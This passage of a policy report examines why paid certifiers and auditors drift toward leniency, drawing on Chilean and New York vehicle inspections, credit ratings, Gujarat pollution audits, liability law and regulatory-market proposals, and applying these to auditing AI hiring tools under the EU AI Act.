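|---|---|---|
| **Station is strict** | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Station is lenient** | 975 | 650 |

Each station does best by copying the other. If the owners expect each other to be strict, both stay strict and earn 1,000 each, but if they expect leniency, both become lenient and earn 650 each. An owner who thinks the rival is equally likely to be strict or lenient can expect to earn about 810 by being lenient and 750 by being strict, so leniency is safer. A single owner of both stations would keep them strict and earn 2,000 in total.

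An expected penalty above 10 per inspection would change this, because a station would then earn more by being strict whatever its rival did. The model has no stable outcome in which one station is strict and the other lenient, so an enforcement agent who compares their pass rates will see nothing unusual.

### New York: a small effect with a clear motive

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) had found much weaker effects in the United States. It analysed 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 stations in New York State, which fixed the price of a test. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by only about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, from an average of 93%, so one or two more cars passed for every 100 that would otherwise have failed.

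The study is more useful for showing why stations were lenient. Bennett and colleagues made four comparisons:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and had almost no effect for newer ones.
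- Stations in their first year responded at least three times as strongly as established ones.
- Competition did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

All four are hard to explain unless stations feared losing customers. The test fee was only $11 or about $27, but most stations also did repairs, and a single family car could bring in more than $2,000 of work a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 but revoked only 66 licences, fewer than one station in a hundred. In the comparison above, G was therefore large and p was small.

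Barahona and colleagues argue that the effect was so much smaller than in Chile because New York was already saturated with competition. A station with no neighbour within two blocks still has plenty of rivals within driving distance, so the New York study measured the effect of adding one more. When they applied a similar method to Santiago, where many firms compete, they also found no clear effect. They cite Californian research in which state officials failed cars at more than twice the rate that private stations did, which suggests that leniency can be widespread even where an extra competitor changes little. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on the effect of going from one firm to two, which is the least certain part of the Chilean evidence.

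### A third rating agency

Inspection stations in Chile and New York did not compete on price, which may have pushed them towards leniency. New York fixed the fee. Chilean stations could charge less than their maximum, but the transport ministry reports that none ever has. Rating agencies had more freedom over fees. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated corporate bond ratings until a rival, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

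*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares how the two older agencies behaved in industries where Fitch grew quickly and in those where it grew more slowly. The older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch's market share did. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine with stricter controls. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

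Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of the paper's estimates, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P had placed in its riskier "speculative" class were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in its safer class, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, but it does not seem to have grown where default was harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where it grew, and that its growth did not track an industry's profits or borrowing. Their results also held when they used only the growth that could have been forecast from Fitch's position in 1995.

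Moody's and S&P rated practically all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Issuers therefore could not suppress a bad rating from either agency, so ratings shopping cannot explain the decline. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits the older agencies could expect, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. If so, requiring certifiers to publish every verdict would stop developers from hiding failures but wouldn't be enough to keep the verdicts strict.

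### The case for competing certifiers

The main counterargument is that a certifier that passes one bad system risks its reputation, and with it the income from every other client. If it has 40 clients who each bring in 50, and a scandal would drive away half of them, the loss L is 1,000 and leniency pays only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. Bolton and colleagues cite the downfall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of how severe the punishment can be, though the case also shows that the threat doesn't always deter.

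For reputation to keep certifiers strict, somebody must also reward strictness. Developers will leave a discredited certifier if employers stop accepting its certificates. But if employers only check that a certificate exists, a reputation for leniency could attract developers.

Competition has improved information in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with the incumbent, A.M. Best. They also cite a study that found positive effects of competition among stock analysts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and the forecasts are short-term, so mistakes show up quickly. By contrast, a corporate bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, and an employer may never learn that a CV-ranking tool rejected its best candidate.

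Competition can also push certifiers to disclose more of their findings, as Lizzeri showed, but that result assumes they report truthfully. Competition could therefore make published results more detailed but less honest. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2013), in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, model an accurate, expensive auditor competing with a cheaper, less accurate one. When auditors can distort their findings, the more accurate one comes under pressure to behave more like the other, even though investors in the model understand the auditors' incentives. The accuracy of the market as a whole does not change, but the more accurate auditor finds it harder to stand out.

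Competition could also lower prices and improve service. Cheaper certificates matter where the gain from certification is small, and rival certifiers of CV-ranking tools might well undercut each other. Chilean drivers, however, gained little in price or service. Stations charged the maximum price, and competition did not improve cleanliness, signage or working equipment. Inspections did become 26% shorter, saving about six and a half minutes, but Barahona and colleagues value this at only about $3 per inspection, even assuming it came entirely from better service rather than carelessness.

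### Competing for the market instead of within it

Barahona and colleagues would have firms compete earlier, by bidding for the exclusive right to inspect cars in a territory. The winner could not then lose drivers to a rival. The idea goes back to Edwin Chadwick, who recommended it for public transport in 1859. Ireland and Portugal already give each inspection market to one operator, and Spain mostly does.

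Bidding can limit the price a monopolist charges. In Chile's existing tenders, firms that meet a minimum technical score compete on price, and the winning bid becomes the maximum fee, usually for ten years. The 59 concessions tendered outside Santiago between 2013 and 2024 averaged just under three bidders each. Larger tenders attracted more bidders and lower bids, so there is no sign that bigger territories would lead to higher fees.

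Barahona and colleagues estimate that the present system raises vehicle emissions by 31.3% in Santiago and 18.6% elsewhere, compared with having one operator per market. They calculated these figures because Chile has not tried single operators in Santiago or its other competitive markets. The calculation treats the pass rates of existing monopolies as truthful and applies effects measured in smaller towns to a capital of more than seven million people. The April 2026 paper says that only delegation to a single firm can resolve the problem. The abstract of a later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), says more cautiously that such delegation "proves effective in reducing approval rates".

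An exclusive right removes a certifier's motive to please clients, but not its motive to save effort. Suppose a monopoly certifier can save 30 by skipping a test but would lose 400 if someone found out. It gains on average by skipping the test whenever the chance of discovery is below 7.5%. Awarding the right through a tender decided mainly on price makes this worse, because the firm that plans to do the least work can bid the lowest. The danger is probably greater for AI than for car exhausts, because examining a CV-ranking tool thoroughly takes skilled labour and a regulator can't easily tell whether it was done.

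An earlier Chilean thesis, *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), also warns that private inspectors may do too little even without competitors. It found that firms learned to distort their pass rates and took that knowledge to other markets, so giving such a firm its own territory might not make it strict again.

One certifier with little competition has a better record. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety tester, has charged manufacturers for certification since 1935. Xu and colleagues observe that manufacturers never gained much power over it, perhaps because it was close to a monopoly or because of its culture. It reorganised as a non-profit in 1935, so it is an uncertain guide to how a commercial monopoly would behave.

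Exclusive territories would also have to be defined differently for AI. A driver needs an inspection station nearby, but a developer in Lisbon can apply to a notified body in Helsinki, so an exclusive right to certify within one country would not stop certifiers from competing for customers. The EU could instead tender the right to assess one type of system, such as remote biometric identification, across the whole Union. The winning body would then need enough capacity to serve every developer of such systems.

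Where a single operator is politically impossible, Barahona and colleagues suggest keeping several and assigning each driver to one. Drivers could switch by trading places with someone assigned elsewhere or by paying a tax. The Commission's new power to assign notified bodies to a small class of AI systems resembles the assignment part of that proposal.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI certifiers?

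AI certification has several of the conditions that encourage leniency. The developer chooses and pays the certifier and wants a pass, while much of the harm from a false pass falls on applicants the AI system rejects. Lenient certifiers are also unlikely to be caught, perhaps even less likely than those who test cars. An exhaust test has a numerical limit, but the AI Act lets developers set their own thresholds, so a lenient certifier can present a generous pass as a reasonable judgement. The Act bans certifiers from consultancy that conflicts with their role, but this will not remove the temptation. Chilean vehicle inspection stations became lenient even though they may not do repairs or any other business.

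A station that fails one car loses one driver, but a certifier of AI systems may have only a handful of developers as clients, some with many products, so losing one could cost it a large share of its income. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts that ratings will be inflated most for such clients.

Other conditions are more favourable to strict certification of AI. If a certifier keeps a copy of the version it examined, another examiner can run the same CVs through it years later and check the result, whereas a car's engine changes with use. Established testing companies also have large businesses outside AI that a scandal could damage. But new specialist firms have less to lose and need clients more, and in New York newcomers responded most strongly to competition.

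A shortage of notified bodies may keep them strict at first. If biometric developers are queuing for assessments in December 2027, a body that refuses one certificate can take the next applicant instead, so G will be small. G will grow as more bodies win designation and begin to have idle staff. A good record in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence of how the same bodies will behave once developers have a real choice between them.

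## Who should choose, pay and punish the auditor?

An auditor profits from leniency when the business it would lose by refusing to pass a system (G) exceeds the chance that its leniency is discovered (p) times the loss that discovery would bring (L). Most proposals for reforming audits would change one of these terms. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer lowers G, re-examining the auditor's work raises p, and fines, lawsuits or a lost licence raise L.

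The best test of such reforms took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have needed a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Until the reforms, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

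### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 plants subject to these private audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and made four changes there:

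- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These second examinations are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

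The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

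Under the new system that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so an influx of more honest auditors can't fully explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution from factories in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined. The paper itself finds a clear fall only for water, and its overall estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

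The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than one and a half times over. Honest audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. If market surveillance authorities pursue only gross discrimination, an honest report that a CV-ranking tool is slightly biased may change nothing.

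### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment doesn't show which parts of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues did find that reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. They also found that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a back-check. These findings suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks each had their own effect, but neither finding comes from a random comparison.

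Higher fees alone probably achieved little. Auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more, so an unchecked auditor would still have made more money by inventing the readings. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

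Random assignment, back-checks and an adequate fixed fee probably need each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with back-checks. Random assignment removes that advantage, but a factory can still offer a bribe, and an auditor can still save money by not measuring anything. Back-checks make both riskier. And if the fixed fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even an honest auditor will do it less thoroughly.

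The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that beating it proved little, and that randomly assigned, independent audits were already common in some Indian states for small public works such as school buildings. The first point limits what we can expect in Europe, because a notified body that already does most of its tests honestly has less room to improve than an auditor who never took a sample. But the objection doesn't weaken the finding that the same firms reported differently under different rules.

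Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say, and the factories pay a fixed price. This is a useful precedent for AI because developers would still pay for audits but could not choose the auditor or bargain over the price. But J-PAL reports no measurements of audit accuracy under the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They put the experiment's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

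The reform did not get every plant to file an audit report. In each year roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed none, and some said the rules didn't apply to them. Developers of AI systems can avoid scrutiny in a similar way, because they are the first to judge whether an Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Assigning auditors at random has no effect on a system that its developer has declared exempt.

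### Rotation and bans on consulting

A common proposal is to let the developer choose its auditor but force it to change auditors every few years. Rotation lowers G, because an auditor in its last permitted year has no future fees from that client to protect. Gujarat's old system barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. An auditor about to lose one client could still attract others by being known as lenient.

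After the energy company Enron collapsed, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator spoke in favour of making companies rotate their financial auditors, but Congress left the idea out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The EU later imposed some rotation on credit rating agencies. The drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the client's business from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of work. For a CV-ranking tool, a non-renewable term of several years might be a sensible compromise, since the auditor would have time to understand the tool but no prospect of reappointment.

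Congress barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit. Suppose an auditor earns 50 from a developer for the audit and 200 for advice on its other software. Refusing a certificate could then cost the auditor 250, instead of the 50 at risk without the consulting work. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a working paper by a law professor in Frankfurt, observes that large accounting firms entering the AI audit market have a reputation to lose, but may also be selling consulting to the same clients.

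The AI Act bans notified bodies from consultancy that creates a conflict of interest, but the ban doesn't cover an auditor that a developer hires voluntarily, as the maker of a CV-ranking tool would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader rules for audits of the most capable general-purpose systems. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to developers, contracts would follow standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and staff moving between developers and auditors in either direction would observe a cooling-off period.

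### Who else could pay?

Organisations that assess the most advanced AI systems get most of their funding from philanthropy and the developers. In an appendix on funding, Brundage and colleagues compare payment by the audited company with payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, and payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors. They think the insurer and regulator models deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend any model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. One of the few tests of an alternative took place in Gujarat.

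A pool run by a regulator comes closest to the Gujarat design. Every developer pays a set fee into the pool, and the regulator picks and pays the auditor. The auditor then depends on the regulator's goodwill instead of the developer's, which is an improvement if the regulator wants accurate findings. But a regulator short of money may prefer the cheapest audit, and a regulator that has publicly praised an AI system may not welcome a bad report about it. Random assignment reduces the second risk because the regulator can't reward agreeable auditors with more work.

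An industry levy separates payment from the verdict even more clearly, because a developer would pay the same whether its tool passed or failed. If makers of recruitment software have combined sales of €400 million a year, a levy of half a per cent would raise €2 million, enough for 40 audits at €50,000 each. But if a trade association runs the scheme, the developers as a group become the client, and they may all prefer lenient audits. Having an independent body run the scheme avoids this problem.

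Deployers might seem the natural buyers of audits, since they want to know whether the tool works. Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that assessors are stricter when users pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed most where the company-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

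If employers paid for audits, they would face two problems that affect investors less. If 500 employers use the same CV-ranking tool, each would rather wait for another to pay for the audit and then read the result. Employers also care more about whether the tool finds good staff than about how it treats the people it rejects. Their audits would therefore probably be too rare and focus on accuracy. A levy on licences could solve the first problem by making all 500 contribute, but the second would remain unless someone else decided what the audits examine.

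Even an auditor paid by an independent fund can lose its work if the developer may refuse it access. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors of frontier systems rely on developers' cooperation for access to future models, which may discourage them from publishing unfavourable findings. The AI Act largely removes this problem for notified bodies by obliging the developer to provide documentation and data, but a voluntary auditor has only the rights in its contract.

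### Why an insurer might want the truth, and still buy too few audits

An insurer loses money when an auditor passes an unsafe system. Suppose developers of CV-ranking tools buy insurance against discrimination claims. Claims average 20 a year for a safe tool and 100 for an unsafe one, and a quarter of the tools are unsafe. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge 40 on average to break even. A rival that spends 10 on an accurate audit can offer developers of safe tools cover for 30 and win all of their business, leaving the first insurer with the unsafe tools. Insurers in this market therefore have good reason to audit and no reason to reward an auditor who calls an unsafe tool safe.

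Brundage and colleagues therefore describe insurers as "natural principals for auditing services". Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which is a possible conflict of interest. Tomei and colleagues make a similar argument based on cyber insurance, where insurers charge more to firms with weak security or refuse to cover them.

But the insurer has an interest only in preventing losses it has to pay for. Suppose the unsafe tool does 1,000 of harm a year and the safe one 200, but only a tenth of this harm leads to successful claims, because most rejected applicants never learn why. If an audit exposes unsafe tools and their developers then fix them, it prevents 200 of harm on average, a quarter of the difference of 800, but saves the insurer only 20. The insurer therefore wouldn't buy an audit costing 50, even though it would be worth having.

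*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) identifies another benefit that the insurer doesn't collect, a signal to clients that a firm's staff are skilled. Its theoretical model concerns professional firms, such as radiology groups, that use AI and need staff who can still catch its mistakes. Clients can't see whether the staff have kept this skill, but a firm can signal it by promising to pay compensation for failures, since a skilled firm expects to pay less often. If an insurer takes over most of the promise and charges every firm the same premium, the insured part costs skilled and unskilled firms the same, so it doesn't help clients tell them apart.

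In the model, the range of job values over which one such promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones is proportional, at best, to

W + (1 + λ)qK

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's capacity to pay claims, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals the firm's skill, and λ is the insurer's mark-up on the premium. With W = 1, K = 10 and λ = 0.2, an insurer that never audits (q = 0) leaves this at 1, the same as the firm could achieve with its own money. An insurer whose audits succeed half the time raises it to 7. Clients gain from being able to tell the firms apart, but they don't pay the insurer for it, so the insurer has too little reason to audit.

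An insurer can also exclude AI risks from its policies, and then it has no need to measure them. Bauer reports that specialist AI liability policies with limits in the tens of millions appeared in 2025 and 2026, but that general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Tomei and colleagues add that many products share the same underlying models, so one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. They also find that common measures of fairness often fail to match what discrimination law requires. An insurer's audit that relied on those measures might therefore not test for what the law requires.

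Compulsory insurance would stop developers and insurers from leaving AI uncovered. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. But compulsory insurance would not give insurers a reason to prevent harm for which nobody can successfully claim, so how well insurance works as a check on AI depends heavily on who can sue whom.

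### Gatekeepers and what they stand to lose

Legal scholars call auditors, rating agencies and similar firms gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can stop misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, a company that needs an auditor's signature can't proceed without it. In theory, a gatekeeper gains less from a client's fraud than the client does (G is small) and risks a reputation it has built with many other clients (L is large).

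Besides hidden mistakes and dependence on one large client, Langenbucher points to a conflict inside the firm: the partner in charge of an account may have more to gain from keeping it than the firm does. Even if the firm has 400 clients, a partner whose bonus depends on one of them has a lot to gain from keeping that client. Reputation gives auditors some reason to be accurate, and Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's old market, but that incentive was plainly too weak there.

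The theory also assumes that an auditor can keep a system off the market by refusing to certify it. This isn't true of a CV-ranking tool, because its developer may assess it through internal control instead.

Lawsuits are the usual proposal for raising L where reputation is not enough. Under a negligence rule, a certifier pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays whenever a product it wrongly certified causes harm, however careful it was.

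Suppose an unsafe tool would cause 1,000 of harm. A careless examination passes it 20% of the time and a careful one 5%, and care costs 30. Under strict liability, a careless certifier expects to pay 200 in damages, while a careful one expects to pay 80, made up of 30 for care and 50 in damages. Under negligence, the careful certifier pays only the 30, provided the court recognises its care. Both rules make care worthwhile here. Their incentives differ when courts can't tell what a careful examination looks like, because under negligence they will then hold some careful certifiers liable and excuse some careless ones.

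Advocates of strict liability, including the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, argue that it spares courts from deciding what reasonable care would have been. They also argue that outside victims are more willing to sue than the client, who may have been the auditor's accomplice, and that an auditor can't make those victims sign away their claims in advance. Some proposals cap the auditor's liability or tie it to client fees to keep it manageable.

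Opponents reply that the public expects auditors to catch everything, although their contracts and powers are much narrower. Unlimited claims from third parties may be impossible to insure. To protect themselves, auditors might also push clients into wasteful precautions. Opponents also raise adverse selection, since an auditor that has to charge honest and fraudulent clients the same price may drive the honest ones away. This last objection is weaker for certifiers who test a product before deciding whether to certify it, because their service is to tell good products from bad ones.

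Neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to outside investors, even after the frauds at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Germany raised the limits on the damages auditors can owe the company that hired them, and removed the limit for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue.

### The breast-implant cases

The leading European dispute over a notified body's liability concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. PIP had appointed the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. A German patient sued TÜV, arguing that it had made no unannounced inspections and that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

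In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that the medical-device directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or review a manufacturer's business records. The court accepted that notified bodies' duties exist to protect patients, but it left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages for a breach. National rules had to treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and could not make them practically impossible.

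According to Langenbucher, national courts then disagreed about whether TÜV was liable, although it had acted as a notified body under the same directive in both countries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2017 that TÜV had met its obligations and was entitled to rely on PIP's documents. French courts found TÜV negligent for issuing certificates without enough diligence, which made compensation possible for thousands of women. The German court later held that patients have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have one in tort, depending on the facts.

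The cases show that a certifier's liability under the AI Act would depend heavily on the exact duties in the legislation. A notified body that does what the text requires has a good defence, even if an obvious extra check would have revealed the fault. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits. Before a scandal occurs, legislators would be wise to write into law any similar duties they want AI certifiers to have, such as running surprise tests or comparing the version on sale with the one they examined.

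The cases also suggest that an AI certifier's liability will vary by country. The Act itself gives victims no right to claim damages. It requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this probably protects developers harmed by a faulty assessment rather than members of the public. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI developer as a manufacturer, but not the certifier. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, so it doesn't obviously help an applicant who lost a job opportunity. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, and that wouldn't have covered certifiers either.

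### Should AI certifiers face strict liability?

Langenbucher argues that the standard objections to strict liability are stronger for AI. Financial auditors work with fairly settled concepts, whereas AI researchers and lawyers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. A certifier may follow the best available method and learn years later that a court prefers another. Insurers would find such claims hard to price, and certifiers worried about liability would demand excessive precautions. Buyers would also read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product, although the certifier might have seen only the data needed to answer one question. The certifier would then pay for faults that the developer could have prevented at lower cost.

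She proposes two other remedies, transparency and better governance. For transparency, certifiers would publish their testing methods and standards in general form, and each product would receive a short certificate or score that explains what the certifier tested without revealing the developer's secrets. For better governance, certifiers would meet independence and competence requirements modelled on those for notified bodies. Developers would set up a body similar to a company's audit committee, with members who understand both the technology and the law, so that the certifier can raise problems without depending on the managers responsible for the product.

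Publishing methods should raise p somewhat, because rivals and researchers could spot a weak test. Langenbucher accepts that it might also lock in poor methods too early and remove certifiers' competitive advantage. But an outsider still couldn't tell from a short score that the certifier had applied a good method carelessly to a particular tool. The committee may protect the certifier from a product manager, but its members serve the developer's company, and a rejected applicant has no seat on it.

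The best reply to Langenbucher is that her first point also counts against a negligence rule. If nobody knows what a careful AI audit looks like, a court will struggle to decide whether a certifier was careful. Strict liability lets the certifier work out which tests are worth their cost. A cap on liability, say ten times the audit fee, would address much of the worry about insurance. Liability could also be limited to the claims in the certificate. A certifier that declares "the tool selects women and men at rates within five percentage points on this set of CVs" can reasonably be held liable for that claim without guaranteeing the whole product.

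That reply works well only for claims of that kind. Under strict liability, a court need not decide whether the certifier was careful, but it must still decide whether the tool was faulty, and the AI Act sets no pass mark for bias. Any form of liability also depends on someone discovering the fault. If leniency is worth 50 to a certifier and the chance of discovery is 2%, the loss on discovery must exceed 2,500 to deter it. A small audit firm whose assets and insurance come to 1,000 can't lose more than that, however large its legal liability. Raising the chance of discovery to 10% would reduce the necessary loss to 500. For harms that victims rarely notice, back-checks look like a better first investment than tougher liability.

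### What the CV-ranking tool's auditor would face

Suppose the auditor of the CV-ranking tool can either test the tool properly or skip the difficult tests and pass it. An easy pass protects 50 of future business, half from this developer and half from others who prefer an easy auditor. Skipping the tests saves another 30. Someone discovers an unjustified pass 5% of the time, and discovery costs the auditor 400. Back-checks raise the chance of discovery to 15%. The figures are invented, but we can use them to compare the reforms.

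| Arrangement | Gain from an easy pass | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 80 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| The same, and the auditor sells it consulting worth 200 | 280 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Compulsory rotation, auditor's final year | 55 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Developer chooses, with tougher liability | 80 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Developer chooses, with back-checks | 80 | 15% | 400 | 60 |
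| Random assignment at a fixed fee | 30 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Random assignment at a fixed fee, with back-checks | 30 | 15% | 400 | 60 |

The expected loss exceeds the gain only in the last row. With random assignment alone, the auditor still has 30 to gain by skipping tests. With back-checks alone, the expected loss is not quite enough to outweigh the business at stake. A single reform could be enough with other numbers. For example, back-checks that raised the chance of discovery above 20% would deter the auditor even if the developer still chose who did the audit. Reaching that level requires a second examiner who can recognise a bad pass, which is harder when checking a ranking for bias than when measuring particles in a chimney. Repeating the auditor's tests on a stored copy of the tool would show whether the auditor reported the results honestly, but not whether it chose the right tests.

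An auditor paid from a regulator's pool or an independently run levy would fall in one of the last two rows, as long as whoever holds the money also assigns the work. An auditor working for an insurer would lose its client if it missed faults that lead to claims, but would risk little by missing other faults. An auditor working for employers would have to measure the tool's accuracy correctly, but might hear few complaints about a superficial bias test.

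Today the auditor fits the first or second row of the table. If the Commission required outside assessment of recruitment systems, the ban on consulting would rule out the second row, but most developers would still choose and pay their auditor.

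## How would a market of licensed private regulators work?

In a regulatory market, developers would still choose and pay the firms that oversee them, but the government would measure what each firm achieves and withdraw the licences of those that fall short. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose this in *Regulatory Markets* to fix two weaknesses in current AI rules. Legislators can't turn broad goals into technical requirements as fast as the technology changes, so they leave the details to industry committees, which end up deciding political questions such as how much bias is acceptable. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such a scheme would regulate.

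### From a public goal to a private licence

The scheme has six steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants in one field. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no hiring practices that disadvantage protected groups without justification.
2. Private firms and non-profits apply for licences to regulate that field. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
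3. The law obliges every company in the field to buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators. The contract, backed by government authority, lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines.
4. The regulator supervises its clients with methods of its own. It might write rules and inspect, or build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the regulators' results. It might compare accident rates among their clients, or try to break into systems they have approved.
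6. It suspends, restricts or revokes the licence of any regulator that fails.

Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The licence sets the same level of public protection for all of them, so they are not supposed to compete on that. This works only as well as the government can measure the protection each regulator provides. If government audits could detect only a doubling or more of the accident rate, a regulator could let accidents rise by half without being caught and offer its clients cheaper, easier supervision.

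Some harms, such as a terrorist using an AI model to make a biological weapon, are too rare to count. For these, Hadfield and Clark would start with the principle that a licensed red-teaming firm must provide "high confidence" that a model does not make such an attack easier. A public group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence, judge the first applicants and refine the criteria with experience. Developers of the most capable models would have to hire a licensed firm by a set date.

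A private regulator would write its own detailed requirements and keep its licence only if they worked. One regulator of CV-ranking tools might require developers to balance their training data, another might ignore the training data and test each finished tool every week with pairs of CVs, and both could hold a licence. A notified body has much less freedom, because the AI Act sets the requirements it checks. Even if it found a better test, it couldn't drop the Act's data requirements.

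Licences could also spare companies some of the cost of differing national rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represent the population, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one puts test cases before a panel of people, like a jury. Each country can choose which regulators to license based on their methods, so a country that distrusts panels can refuse the seventh. A developer then picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell.

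Hadfield set out the general model in a 2017 book, and she and Clark applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The preprint discussed two failures of private oversight at length: the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. The 2026 article covers both more briefly. It adds the red-teaming example and a critique of what governments have done since 2019, including the AI Act's reliance on standards bodies and China's rules for generative AI.

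### When does careful auditing pay?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a mathematical model of a similar market in *Both eyes open* (2024). The full title of an earlier version (2023) included "Regulatory Markets". The published paper refers to auditors, but Bova et al. expect much of the analysis to apply to private regulators too.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The government only sets the rules for paying auditors. Each auditor first chooses to be careful or careless. A careful auditor detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6 but loses 1, because good tools and staff are expensive. A careless auditor detects nothing and breaks even. Companies see which kind of auditor they have and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a careful auditor.

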